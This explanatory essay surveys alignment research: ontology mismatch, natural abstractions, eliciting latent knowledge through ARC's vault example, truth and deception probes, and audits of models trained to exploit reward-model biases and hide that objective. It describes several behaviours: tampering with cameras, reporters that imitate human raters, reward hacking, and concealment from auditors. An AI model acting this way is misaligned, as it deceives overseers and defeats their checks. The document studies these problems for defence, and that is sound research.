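In an invented example, the old model has two states for a resident, comfortable (utility 1) and in pain (utility 0). A camera shows her lying calmly 90% of the time if she is comfortable and 20% of the time if she is in pain. The new model has two unnamed states, J and K, in which she lies calmly 80% and 30% of the time. Translating J as comfort and K as pain gives a total mismatch in the new model's observations of 0.10 bits, while the opposite translation gives 2.69 bits. If turning her in bed makes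 J more likely, as it made comfort more likely in the old model, that supports the same translation. J then gets a utility close to 1 and K a utility close to 0. The utilities need not be exactly 1 and 0 because the map can be partial. For example, treating J as comfort with probability 6/7 and as pain with probability 1/7 would reproduce its 80% exactly.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that wants to stand at the right-hand end. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map between the two models from ten runs of a search program matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position had 0, as one would hope.

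De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind, requires too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

A more important limit here is that the method compares states only by what the agent would observe and what its actions would do. Suppose the new model has a third state, in which the resident is in pain but sedated and lies calmly 90% of the time. The observations in this state match those in the comfort state exactly and differ from those in the pain state by 1.65 bits. Unless her response to some action distinguishes this state from comfort, the method will tend to treat it as comfort and give it a high utility. The daughter would object, but the old model doesn't record her objection.

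### When a better model has no such variable

Demski's example of ontology mismatch in people is depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, as when poor sleep leads to low energy, which leads to isolation, which makes sleep worse. Suppose people could not grasp this more detailed picture, but an AI could. The AI might understand every link and still have no variable for depression. It is then unclear what the AI should do for people who want depression gone.

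An AI treating depression shouldn't aim to convince patients that they are cured. It also shouldn't adopt their cruder model of depression, because it would then treat them less well than it could.

Wentworth suggests treating the two ontologies as languages. The AI would find the most faithful translation of "depression" into its own terms and pursue that. Demski objects that a good translation may not exist. He would want the AI to notice this and hold back, but an AI told to find the best translation will act on the best one available, even if it is bad. He also sees no strong reason why the people being helped should accept translation as the standard.

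A translation can also fit every known case and fail once the AI acts on it. Suppose the care-home AI translates "depressed" as having at least four of six problems, including poor sleep, poor appetite and staying in bed, and this matches all the doctors' past diagnoses. The AI could then bring a resident below four with a sleeping pill, a food supplement and an instruction to staff to get her up at eight, even if she remained miserable.

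Demski's own standard is that the AI should use models that the people who want help have reason to believe track what they care about. They need to expect the AI's estimate of depression to correlate robustly with the truth, not just with their own estimates, since the AI could match those by fooling them. They may well trust the AI's estimate more than their own. Demski compares the AI to a psychiatrist with a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would defer to such a person about how depressed someone is, even when judging their own depression.

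This standard handles the mismatch better because it doesn't require the AI's variables to match anyone else's. But it depends on people's beliefs about the AI, which can be wrong. Training an AI to meet the standard rewards anything that makes it look reliable, just as training it on ratings rewards anything that pleases the inspector. Demski wants people to examine the AI's design as well as its record, but this helps only to the extent that they understand what they find.

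The standard also gives less guidance when what people care about may not exist as a single thing. There is then no independent fact about which estimate is more accurate, and Demski leaves it to people to say what a better model would be. Doctors have well-developed views about what would make a better model of depression. Demski's ancestor worshipper would have nobody to ask, since she wouldn't trust her own reaction to losing her central belief. Demski offers the standard as a step in the right direction, and adds that people might instead approve of what an AI does without being convinced that it tracks every variable they care about.

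### Concepts that many minds would share

Translation would be much less of a problem if the AI arrived at the same concepts as people on its own. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that it often would. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on certain compact summaries of the world because these carry the information relevant for prediction.

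Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that most details of a thing have no predictable effect far away. Random movements of the air drown out the effect of any one molecule in a tree before it reaches an observer across a field, but the fact that there is a tree remains useful to that observer. A learner that can't track every molecule therefore does well to keep summary facts like this one. Wentworth thinks this is why neural networks with different designs and training data often have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees.

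Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. Take two parts of the world that an agent can observe, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by observing the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

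The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any small region, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in a distant one.

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

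Suppose the care home has an east wing, a west wing and one boiler. Every bedroom is between 19 and 23 degrees when the boiler works and between 10 and 14 when it has failed. Within those ranges the rooms vary independently. A nurse uses the latent "the boiler is working". Her latent is natural because she can work it out from the thermometers in either wing, and once she knows it, the temperatures in one wing don't help her predict those in the other.

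The AI has no such variable. It uses the exact water pressure in the boiler, which also makes the two wings independent. The wings share one piece of information, whether the rooms are warm or cold, and any latent variable that makes them independent has to contain it. Each pressure must therefore correspond to either a working boiler or a failed one, and someone who knew which could translate the AI's variable into the nurse's.

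Redundancy is necessary because Bob's latent might be just a complete list of the temperatures in the east wing, or in the west wing. Either list satisfies mediation trivially. Each list can determine Alice's latent only if she can recover it from either wing alone. The result also tolerates small errors. If each wing left 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the boiler, a latent that made the wings exactly independent would leave at most 0.1 bits.

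The evidence for pain is less clear-cut than the evidence about a boiler. One restless night or one untouched lunch doesn't settle whether a resident is in pain, but a month of nights or a month of lunches alone might come close. Wentworth and Lorell similarly improve an example about a die of unknown bias by splitting 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, which give nearly the same estimate of the bias.

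### What the theorem leaves out

The assumptions exclude much of what makes the pointers problem hard. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the two parts, whereas developers worry most about an AI that predicts far better than they do. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, and Bob's latent must account for everything that connects the parts. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only when the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines by itself.

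Finally, a guarantee that the AI's variables determine comfort doesn't provide a way to calculate comfort from them. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this objection to Wentworth's earlier results in a 2023 critique. Those results cover how much information a variable carries but not how the variable encodes it. An encrypted record of a resident's pain carries all the information in the original but is useless to someone without the key.

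Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that what counts as redundant depends on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, you can tell which side both are on from the position of either one. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and neither of those numbers gives any information about the other. Wentworth replied that physical influences act locally, which strongly favors one way of dividing the world into variables. Jenner doubted this because the midpoint description also seems reasonable.

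Their third objection was that the earlier theorems applied only at infinite distance, while most concepts people use are relevant at short distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later said the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem covers finite systems and approximate latents, but it still takes the division into parts as given and doesn't address encoding.

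A reader of the critique asked about the number three. Nobody can tell from a rug alone that it is one of three objects on the floor, so "three" isn't redundant across the objects. Some things people value have the same structure. An inspector couldn't work out from one resident's day whether a home treats its residents fairly. Fairness might be redundant across months, but then somebody has to choose months as the parts.

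Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the hypothesis was largely empirical and regretted the lack of major experiments on it. The theorems show what would follow if people and AIs both used latents of the right kind, but not that the concepts people care about are natural latents.

### What people value, and "human values"

The things people care about, such as comfort, pain and friendship, could be natural abstractions even if "human values" is not one, because a concept of human values would also have to cover how people weigh these things against one another. An AI could understand what falls and freedom are, and know that a resident with poor balance wants to walk in the garden alone. It might still have no representation of how much risk is acceptable.

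*Alignment By Default* blurred this distinction. Wentworth wrote there that "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He worded his 70% estimate as the chance of a simple embedding of "human values".

He later said that the essay had communicated the point poorly. He endorses the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. He said the 70% had been for this claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis together, and that he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures.

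The clarification weakens his overall estimate for alignment by default. If the 70% covers only the inputs, there may be no single representation of human values for further training to use.

Another reader distinguished two ways in which "human values" could be natural. The concept could be like a sphere, which most civilisations would think of without ever meeting a human, or like the shape of the human body, which an alien would be unlikely to think of unprompted but would soon need a concept for if it dealt with people. The second is much more plausible, since an AI that works with people has good reason to keep some summary of what they want. But there may be several reasonable summaries, as Steiner argued with his comparison to approximations of pi. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely than human values to be natural abstractions, though perhaps only in a world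 where most minds are human.

### Evidence that representations converge

Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already narrowed down what a word could mean. Neural networks also contain a good deal of structure that people can interpret.

The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. To test this, researchers show pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare the two models' internal activations.

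One measure counts shared neighbours. For each picture, it finds the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. It then finds the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and counts how many belong to the same ten pictures. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities. Both measures were higher for more capable models, which seemed to support the hypothesis.

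In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of vision and language models. They identified two reasons why scores can rise with size even if the models have nothing in common. The first is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each input. Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. The neighbour measure hardly has this problem, because its expected chance score is 10 in 1,023, or about 1%, at any width.

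The second reason is that deeper models have more chances of a high score. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the best match many times. They then counted only the similarity above a threshold that shuffled captions rarely exceed. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other, but not about how close they are.

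Others dispute how much this weakens the original hypothesis. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting for the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they regard convergence of the whole pattern as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the contrast between the measures is hard to interpret because they differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

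A more basic objection is that nobody has settled what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that on a limited sample, a loose enough standard makes convergence almost trivial. Models of different widths generally can't meet a standard that requires identical distances. Whether two representations match also depends on the inputs, since they may agree on one set and differ on another.

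That last point matters for the care home because, on ordinary days, "the residents are well" and "the inspector will enter a good rating" are nearly always both true or both false. Two networks could agree closely on which days are similar even if one represented welfare and the other ratings. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that measured similarity may partly reflect spurious correlations, so it can't establish what a representation is about. The frog's response to flies and pellets raises the same difficulty.

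Agreement between models also doesn't show that they agree with people. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Wentworth suspects that this comes partly from the networks' design, which favours repeating patterns. If so, other designs may match people more closely, but the example shows that a network can name objects well without recognising them the way people do.

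The captioned-picture tests are even less direct evidence about values. An AI that grouped situations as nurses do would probably need fewer examples to learn what nurses want. Some researchers recommend matching human representations for this reason, though they describe it as helpful but not sufficient. An AI could group together every case of a resident tied to her chair, as a nurse would, and still have to learn that the nurse objects to tying residents up.

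## Getting an AI to report what it knows

Suppose the care-home AI represents whether each resident is in pain. Before approving a plan, its developers could ask it whether the plan will leave anyone in pain. But they would have to train it to answer, and people would mark the answers. The AI could learn to say what it knows about the residents or what the people marking its answers would conclude. This is the same ambiguity as before, but it now concerns the AI's answers rather than its goals. Researchers call the task of getting the AI to say what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

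### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the Alignment Research Center's report on this problem, describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it while she watches through a camera. The AI contains a *predictor*, which takes recent footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a high rating.

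The search might choose actions that swap the diamond for a fake, or that make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, because the footage would look perfect. The owner could install more cameras, but she would then be competing with her own AI. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, developers who keep making their measurements harder to fool may get AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

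However, the predictor can foresee the footage only by working out what the actions will do, so it presumably represents the theft somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. The developers train the reporter on scenes that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes that people can't judge.

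Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's description of the scene into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief.

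| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond in the vault? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the vault? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that no person could detect | No | Yes |

The training data contain scenes like the first two rows, so both reporters get a perfect score. If the raters make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the other reporter, as in Demski's argument about feedback. But even perfect labels don't determine which reporter the developers will get.

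In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove versions of both points. They count an answer as honest if the AI considers it the most probable, so an honest answer can be false. In one example, an AI learns from an engineer's labels, all of which are right, to say whether code is correct. It may learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and the two give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for her to find.

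If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every AI that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor some optimal AIs over others may still produce an imitator. The second result shows that this is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is, and real training methods may favor some optimal AIs. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the people questioning it use the same variables, so their results don't address ontology mismatch.

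### Better-informed raters

Christiano and colleagues test proposals by playing a game. One player suggests a training method, and the other describes a world in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. They reject the method if even one such world is plausible, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail on any particular system.

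An obvious proposal is to train the reporter on scenes that would fool an observer but whose outcome somebody knows. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and label the footage herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks for 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer scores worse in training, because its answer contradicts the operator's label.

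A reporter that imitates a more thorough observer could check all hundred weaknesses using only what people already know, and agree with the operator every time. But it would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody understands.

AI assistants might help people to understand that physics too. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone hopes. Even then, gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than people would need to learn them through experiments and explanations. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds that way. So even if the reporter imitated the best-informed people the developers could produce with the resources they had, the vault's AI might still know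 more than those people.

*Imitative generalisation* is an attempt to close this gap by searching directly for the changes to a person's world model that would most improve her predictions. But the best model might have no variable for a diamond, which is the ontology mismatch problem again, and she could then label only the footage itself. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people who examined such a model could eventually recognise which parts corresponded to diamonds, but they have no general account of how those people would know they were right.

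### Penalties on the reporter

Better labels alone seem to produce a better-informed human simulator. The alternative is to penalise some feature of how the reporter works, so that training favours the direct translator when both reporters give the same answers.

Penalising complexity could favour the translator over the human simulator, but only if human concepts can be defined briefly in the predictor's terms. The translator needs only those definitions, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes ten million bits to describe how people interpret footage. If the predictor tracks whole objects, a few hundred bits might specify which of its variables means that the diamond is in the vault. If it tracks atoms, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond and which as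 a wall. With a larger predictor whose concepts no human would recognise, the definitions might need a hundred million bits. The human simulator would still need ten million, because it uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues work through a version of this in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of full and empty squares that changes step by step according to simple rules. They imagine people in this world who know objects only by how they move and collide. The human simulator needs these people's rules of thumb, while the translator needs the exact pattern of squares that makes up each object. As objects get bigger, the patterns lengthen in proportion to the number of squares, but the rules of thumb lengthen more slowly. The translator can therefore become more complex than the human simulator. The feedback model would then have an advantage in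 description length even before any rater made a mistake.

They concede that a translator between people and physics could not grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about messy differences that don't correspond to a simple change of scale. A predictor that already models people well would make the human simulator even simpler.

Limiting the reporter's computation time seems better suited to large predictors. The human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning to answer a question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This fails if the reasoning needed for the training scenes is easy. Reproducing it then takes a fixed amount of computation, and looking things up in a predictor with ten trillion variables could take more. Harder scenes might not help, since both reporters could fail on a scene that depends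 on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues still found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, because it might be possible to design training scenes in which translation saves a lot of time.

Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the footage last. Developers could penalise a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief takes the diamond on Monday, leaving a screen that shows a picture of it, and the screen rips on Wednesday. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed Monday's events, but the human simulator also needs Wednesday's, because its answer depends on whether anyone will notice the theft.

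The counterexample is a more careful thief, who rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not steal it. The fastest reporter stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so, so in this case it answers that the diamond is safe.

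Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across two scenes in which the actions are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably simulating a person. To avoid detection, a dishonest reporter would have to give consistent answers under every check that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it always could, and that this would sometimes take less computation than translating, though they call the argument far from watertight.

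One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a human simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person couldn't rule out.

All these penalties assume perfect labels. Yudkowsky expects labelling errors to be a serious obstacle for powerful AI, but Christiano and colleagues think developers can probably manage them. Developers could discard answers that raters are unsure about, train another AI to point out how a rater might be wrong, and recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most. If 10,000 examples were enough to train a reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. These measures help only if training already favours the translator when the labels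 are perfect, and nobody has shown how to ensure that. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Looking for the normal explanation

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the Alignment Research Center's later approach. Developers look for the normal reason why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond, which is usually that the diamond is there and nobody moves it. They then check whether the same reason applies to a new plan. If the predictor expects to see a diamond for some other reason, they can reject the plan without understanding the trick.

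The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal and fire when their squares are full. Each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time. Scientists who see only the readings guess that something, which they call a glider, travels from A to B. They also train a model to predict the readings. The model works by filling a grid at random and applying the rules of the game, but the scientists don't know this.

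A glider is a pattern of five full squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps, so it covers the 25 squares in 100 steps. One explanation of the correlation is that gliders sometimes appear in the starting grid and meet nothing on the way. A rough calculation based on this explanation gives a rate of 0.004%, which is too low but forty times the rate expected by chance. A program would check whether a glider appeared and had a clear path to decide whether it caused a new pair of readings. The aim is to automate this check without anyone needing to know what a glider looks like.

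Other patterns can also set off both sensors. One called an acorn might account for 0.01% of the correlation, and gliders for the rest. The scientists could require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data, and one that mentions only gliders would meet this standard. They would then treat a new case as suspicious if any explanation that met the standard failed to cover it, so they would flag cases caused by acorns.

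This test may also reject real gliders. A *glider gun* is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. If the training data contain no guns, the explanation will describe only gliders that formed by chance, and a glider from a gun will look like an anomaly. The same problem could arise in the care home if a new treatment made a resident comfortable for the first time. The centre suggests looking for the latest common cause of both readings, which would be the glider itself, however it arose, but isn't sure this will work. The centre also has to prevent the test from rejecting everything, since any new case has some rare feature that a narrower explanation could exclude.

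Under this approach, a concept refers only to things whose features go together for the usual reason. An atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because its colour, seeds and flavour go together thanks to a copying machine. The centre came to regard this as correct. For example, someone who asks an AI to take her across town does not want it to kill her and assemble a perfect copy at the other end.

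According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the plan requires a formal definition of an explanation, a way to find sufficiently specific explanations, and a way to check whether a given case happened because of one. The centre had no simple reason to expect it could find specific enough explanations, and considered this the main technical risk.

The Alignment Research Center has since shifted its emphasis. In its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, anomaly detection is an optional part of a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, describes a move to theory about simple networks with random weights. The researchers conjecture that whatever one can estimate by running a network on random inputs, one can estimate at least as well from its structure. In *Returning to ARC*,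 the center's returning executive director made mechanistic explanations of neural networks, and their use against misalignment, his main focus for six months. These conjectures about random networks are still far from providing a reporter for a large trained model.

### Probes that look for truth

Other researchers have looked for truth inside language models with simpler tools. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which needs no labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and runs both through a language model. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's internal activations, gives each statement a probability of being true. Call these *p*₊ and *p*₋. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

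(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly.

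However, exchanging true and false throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so somebody still has to decide which is which. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved a more serious limitation: a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. "The inspector would answer yes" is as consistent as "the answer is yes", because the inspector doesn't accept both a statement and its opposite, so consistency alone can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator. In one of their experiments, they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each text, and the probe learned to detect the word. In another, they included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe tended to track her opinion.

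*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues, used labels and a more direct test. They built 12 datasets and fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts without "Bob" and tested them on prompts with it. Probes on the models' middle layers usually gave the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the models' performance on prompts without "Bob" and prompts with it, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training data.

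This is encouraging because the models still contained the correct answer in a form that a simple probe could read. But the researchers had created the errors themselves and knew the right answers. A network that learned its errors in ordinary training might store the truth in a form that is harder to read, or might represent facts that no human could label even in easy cases.

Fabien Roger and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets that were closer to the vault. Each example had several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred, and in some examples tampering made all the measurements positive even though the outcome hadn't occurred. The task was to tell real successes from faked ones, given a model that could predict the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for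 "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors that flag cases where a model's internal activations differ from those on trusted data. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not all.

More recent work has mostly concerned lying. In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still didn't consider this good enough for a robust defence.

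Later that year, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. All three detection methods they tested systematically missed certain kinds of lie. The methods did worst where a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied, which is where a reliable probe would be most useful.

A probe for lying may also miss the human simulator. Such a probe depends on some internal sign that the model is saying something it represents as false. A human simulator can report what a person would believe without intending to deceive and without comparing that belief with the truth.

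OpenAI researchers tried training for honesty directly in late 2025. They had GPT-5 Thinking write a "confession" after its main answer, admitting any way it had broken its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on how honest it seemed to a grader, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. When the main answer hid a shortcoming, the model often admitted it in the confession, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Removing the penalty for telling the truth gives the model less reason to lie. But a grader still has to judge whether the confession is honest, so where the grader can't tell, training could still produce either of the two reporters.

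### What honest answers would add to a goal

An honest reporter would remove one important reason for tampering. The vault's AI could choose plans by whether the diamond will really be there, and the care-home AI by whether anyone will be in pain. Both would lose points for a plan that only looked good, even if no human could see what was wrong with it.

Christiano and colleagues want honest answers only to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. For example, the reporter should reveal that the happy people on camera are actors, but it needn't settle whether a strawberry built from scratch is really a strawberry. If someone who thinks bad air causes flu asks whether there was bad air at a party, Christiano and colleagues would not reject a method for handling that question badly. This limit makes the problem easier, but it leaves out Demski's ancestor worshipper,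 whose questions may not have a clear answer in the AI's terms.

Honest answers also would not determine how much each outcome matters, such as what risk of a fall is acceptable for a walk in the garden. Christiano and colleagues hope to leave most such decisions to people's future selves. A person would use honest answers about the next 24 hours to compare the versions of herself that different plans would produce, and choose the one she most trusted to judge for her. She might prefer a version who had eaten and was unhurt. That version would choose another in the same way, and after many steps the last one would judge the AI's original action. The AI would have to predict these choices, but not in detail, because it could mostly keep people safe and preserve their options until they had worked out what they wanted.

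This gives an AI something to aim at without a complete theory of human values, but small errors could accumulate along the chain. An honest reporter would also miss one kind of manipulation. Suppose somebody chooses a ten-second advertisement so cleverly that a person who watches it decides five years later to devote her life to making paperclips. No single day would look wrong to her, and a truthful account of each day would contain nothing alarming. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing her with the people she would have become after seeing other advertisements, most of whom would not care about paperclips. That comparison requires reliable answers about what would have happened otherwise, and getting them may be a separate open problem.

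The developers would still have to train an AI to pursue the resulting goal. They could reward it based on what an honest reporter said about each plan, but a schemer would earn those rewards too. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but hope that a method for favouring honest reporters would also help developers favour AIs with the right motives, since both tasks require choosing between systems that score equally well.

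## What trained models have been found to learn

Researchers have begun to test whether trained models have learned the task or the *grader* (the person, program or model that scores an AI's output). A test needs a situation in which the two call for different behaviour, and it must allow for a model that has learned neither. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. So a model that does the task badly hasn't necessarily learned to pursue its score.

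### A model that had read about its grader's biases

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model, and the methods they developed informed later audits of production models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

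The researchers first trained the model to predict documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend a film, urge people to vote, or put a country's population in brackets after its name. This taught the model about the biases without rewarding it for acting on them. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and scored each answer by how many of the relevant biases it exploited. They trained the model on pairs of these answers, making the high-scoring answer more likely and the low-scoring one less likely. They left out every example that involved any of five chosen biases.

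After this training, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often, although the training had not rewarded those habits. The documents had described reward models as favouring both the held-out and the rewarded habits, so the model seems to have learned something like "give reward models what they favour", rather than just a list of separate habits. This depended on the training method, since a version that only learned to imitate the high-scoring answers did not extend the behaviour to the held-out biases.

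These results could also mean that the model learned to do whatever odd things the documents describe, regardless of who favours them. Ruling this out would require documents in which reward models penalise some equally odd habit. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a component of the network that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read about one, but either explanation would predict that. In the original Llama model, the same component responded to chemistry and machine learning, so it isn't obviously a representation of a grader.

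The replication's preference training used another language model's judgments of which biases each answer exploited, in place of a reward model. The model being trained had also read a description of its supposed grader's flaws before it received any reward. The experiment is good evidence that a general tendency to please the grader can form under these conditions, but it doesn't show how easily one forms in ordinary training.

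A final round of training taught the model to conceal its objective. An automated questioner could get the model to explain that it was exploiting the biases of reward models before this training, but almost never afterwards. Marks and colleagues' model had revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples when asked to continue a passage describing the assistant in the third person. The same approach failed on the replica, so even a close copy can behave differently under audit.

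The way researchers implant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator examine 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. With the most effective tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 58% of attempts overall, but in more than 80% of attempts on the models trained with documents. Goals that arise in ordinary training might not come from such documents, so results on planted goals probably overstate how easily an auditor would find them.

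### Biases that models find for themselves

Real reward models have biases that look just as arbitrary. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading openly available reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

A model can learn to exploit a bias in its reward without being told about it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave a language-model judge a known bias, such as favouring a certain tone or answers that praise themselves, and used its scores as the reward. A judge without the bias provided a clean score for comparison. In six of eight settings, after a certain point in training, the biased score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. In the other two, the favoured behaviour was rare at first, and the researchers suspect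 that the model needed more training to discover it. This fits Turner's point that a system has to try a behaviour before reward can strengthen it.

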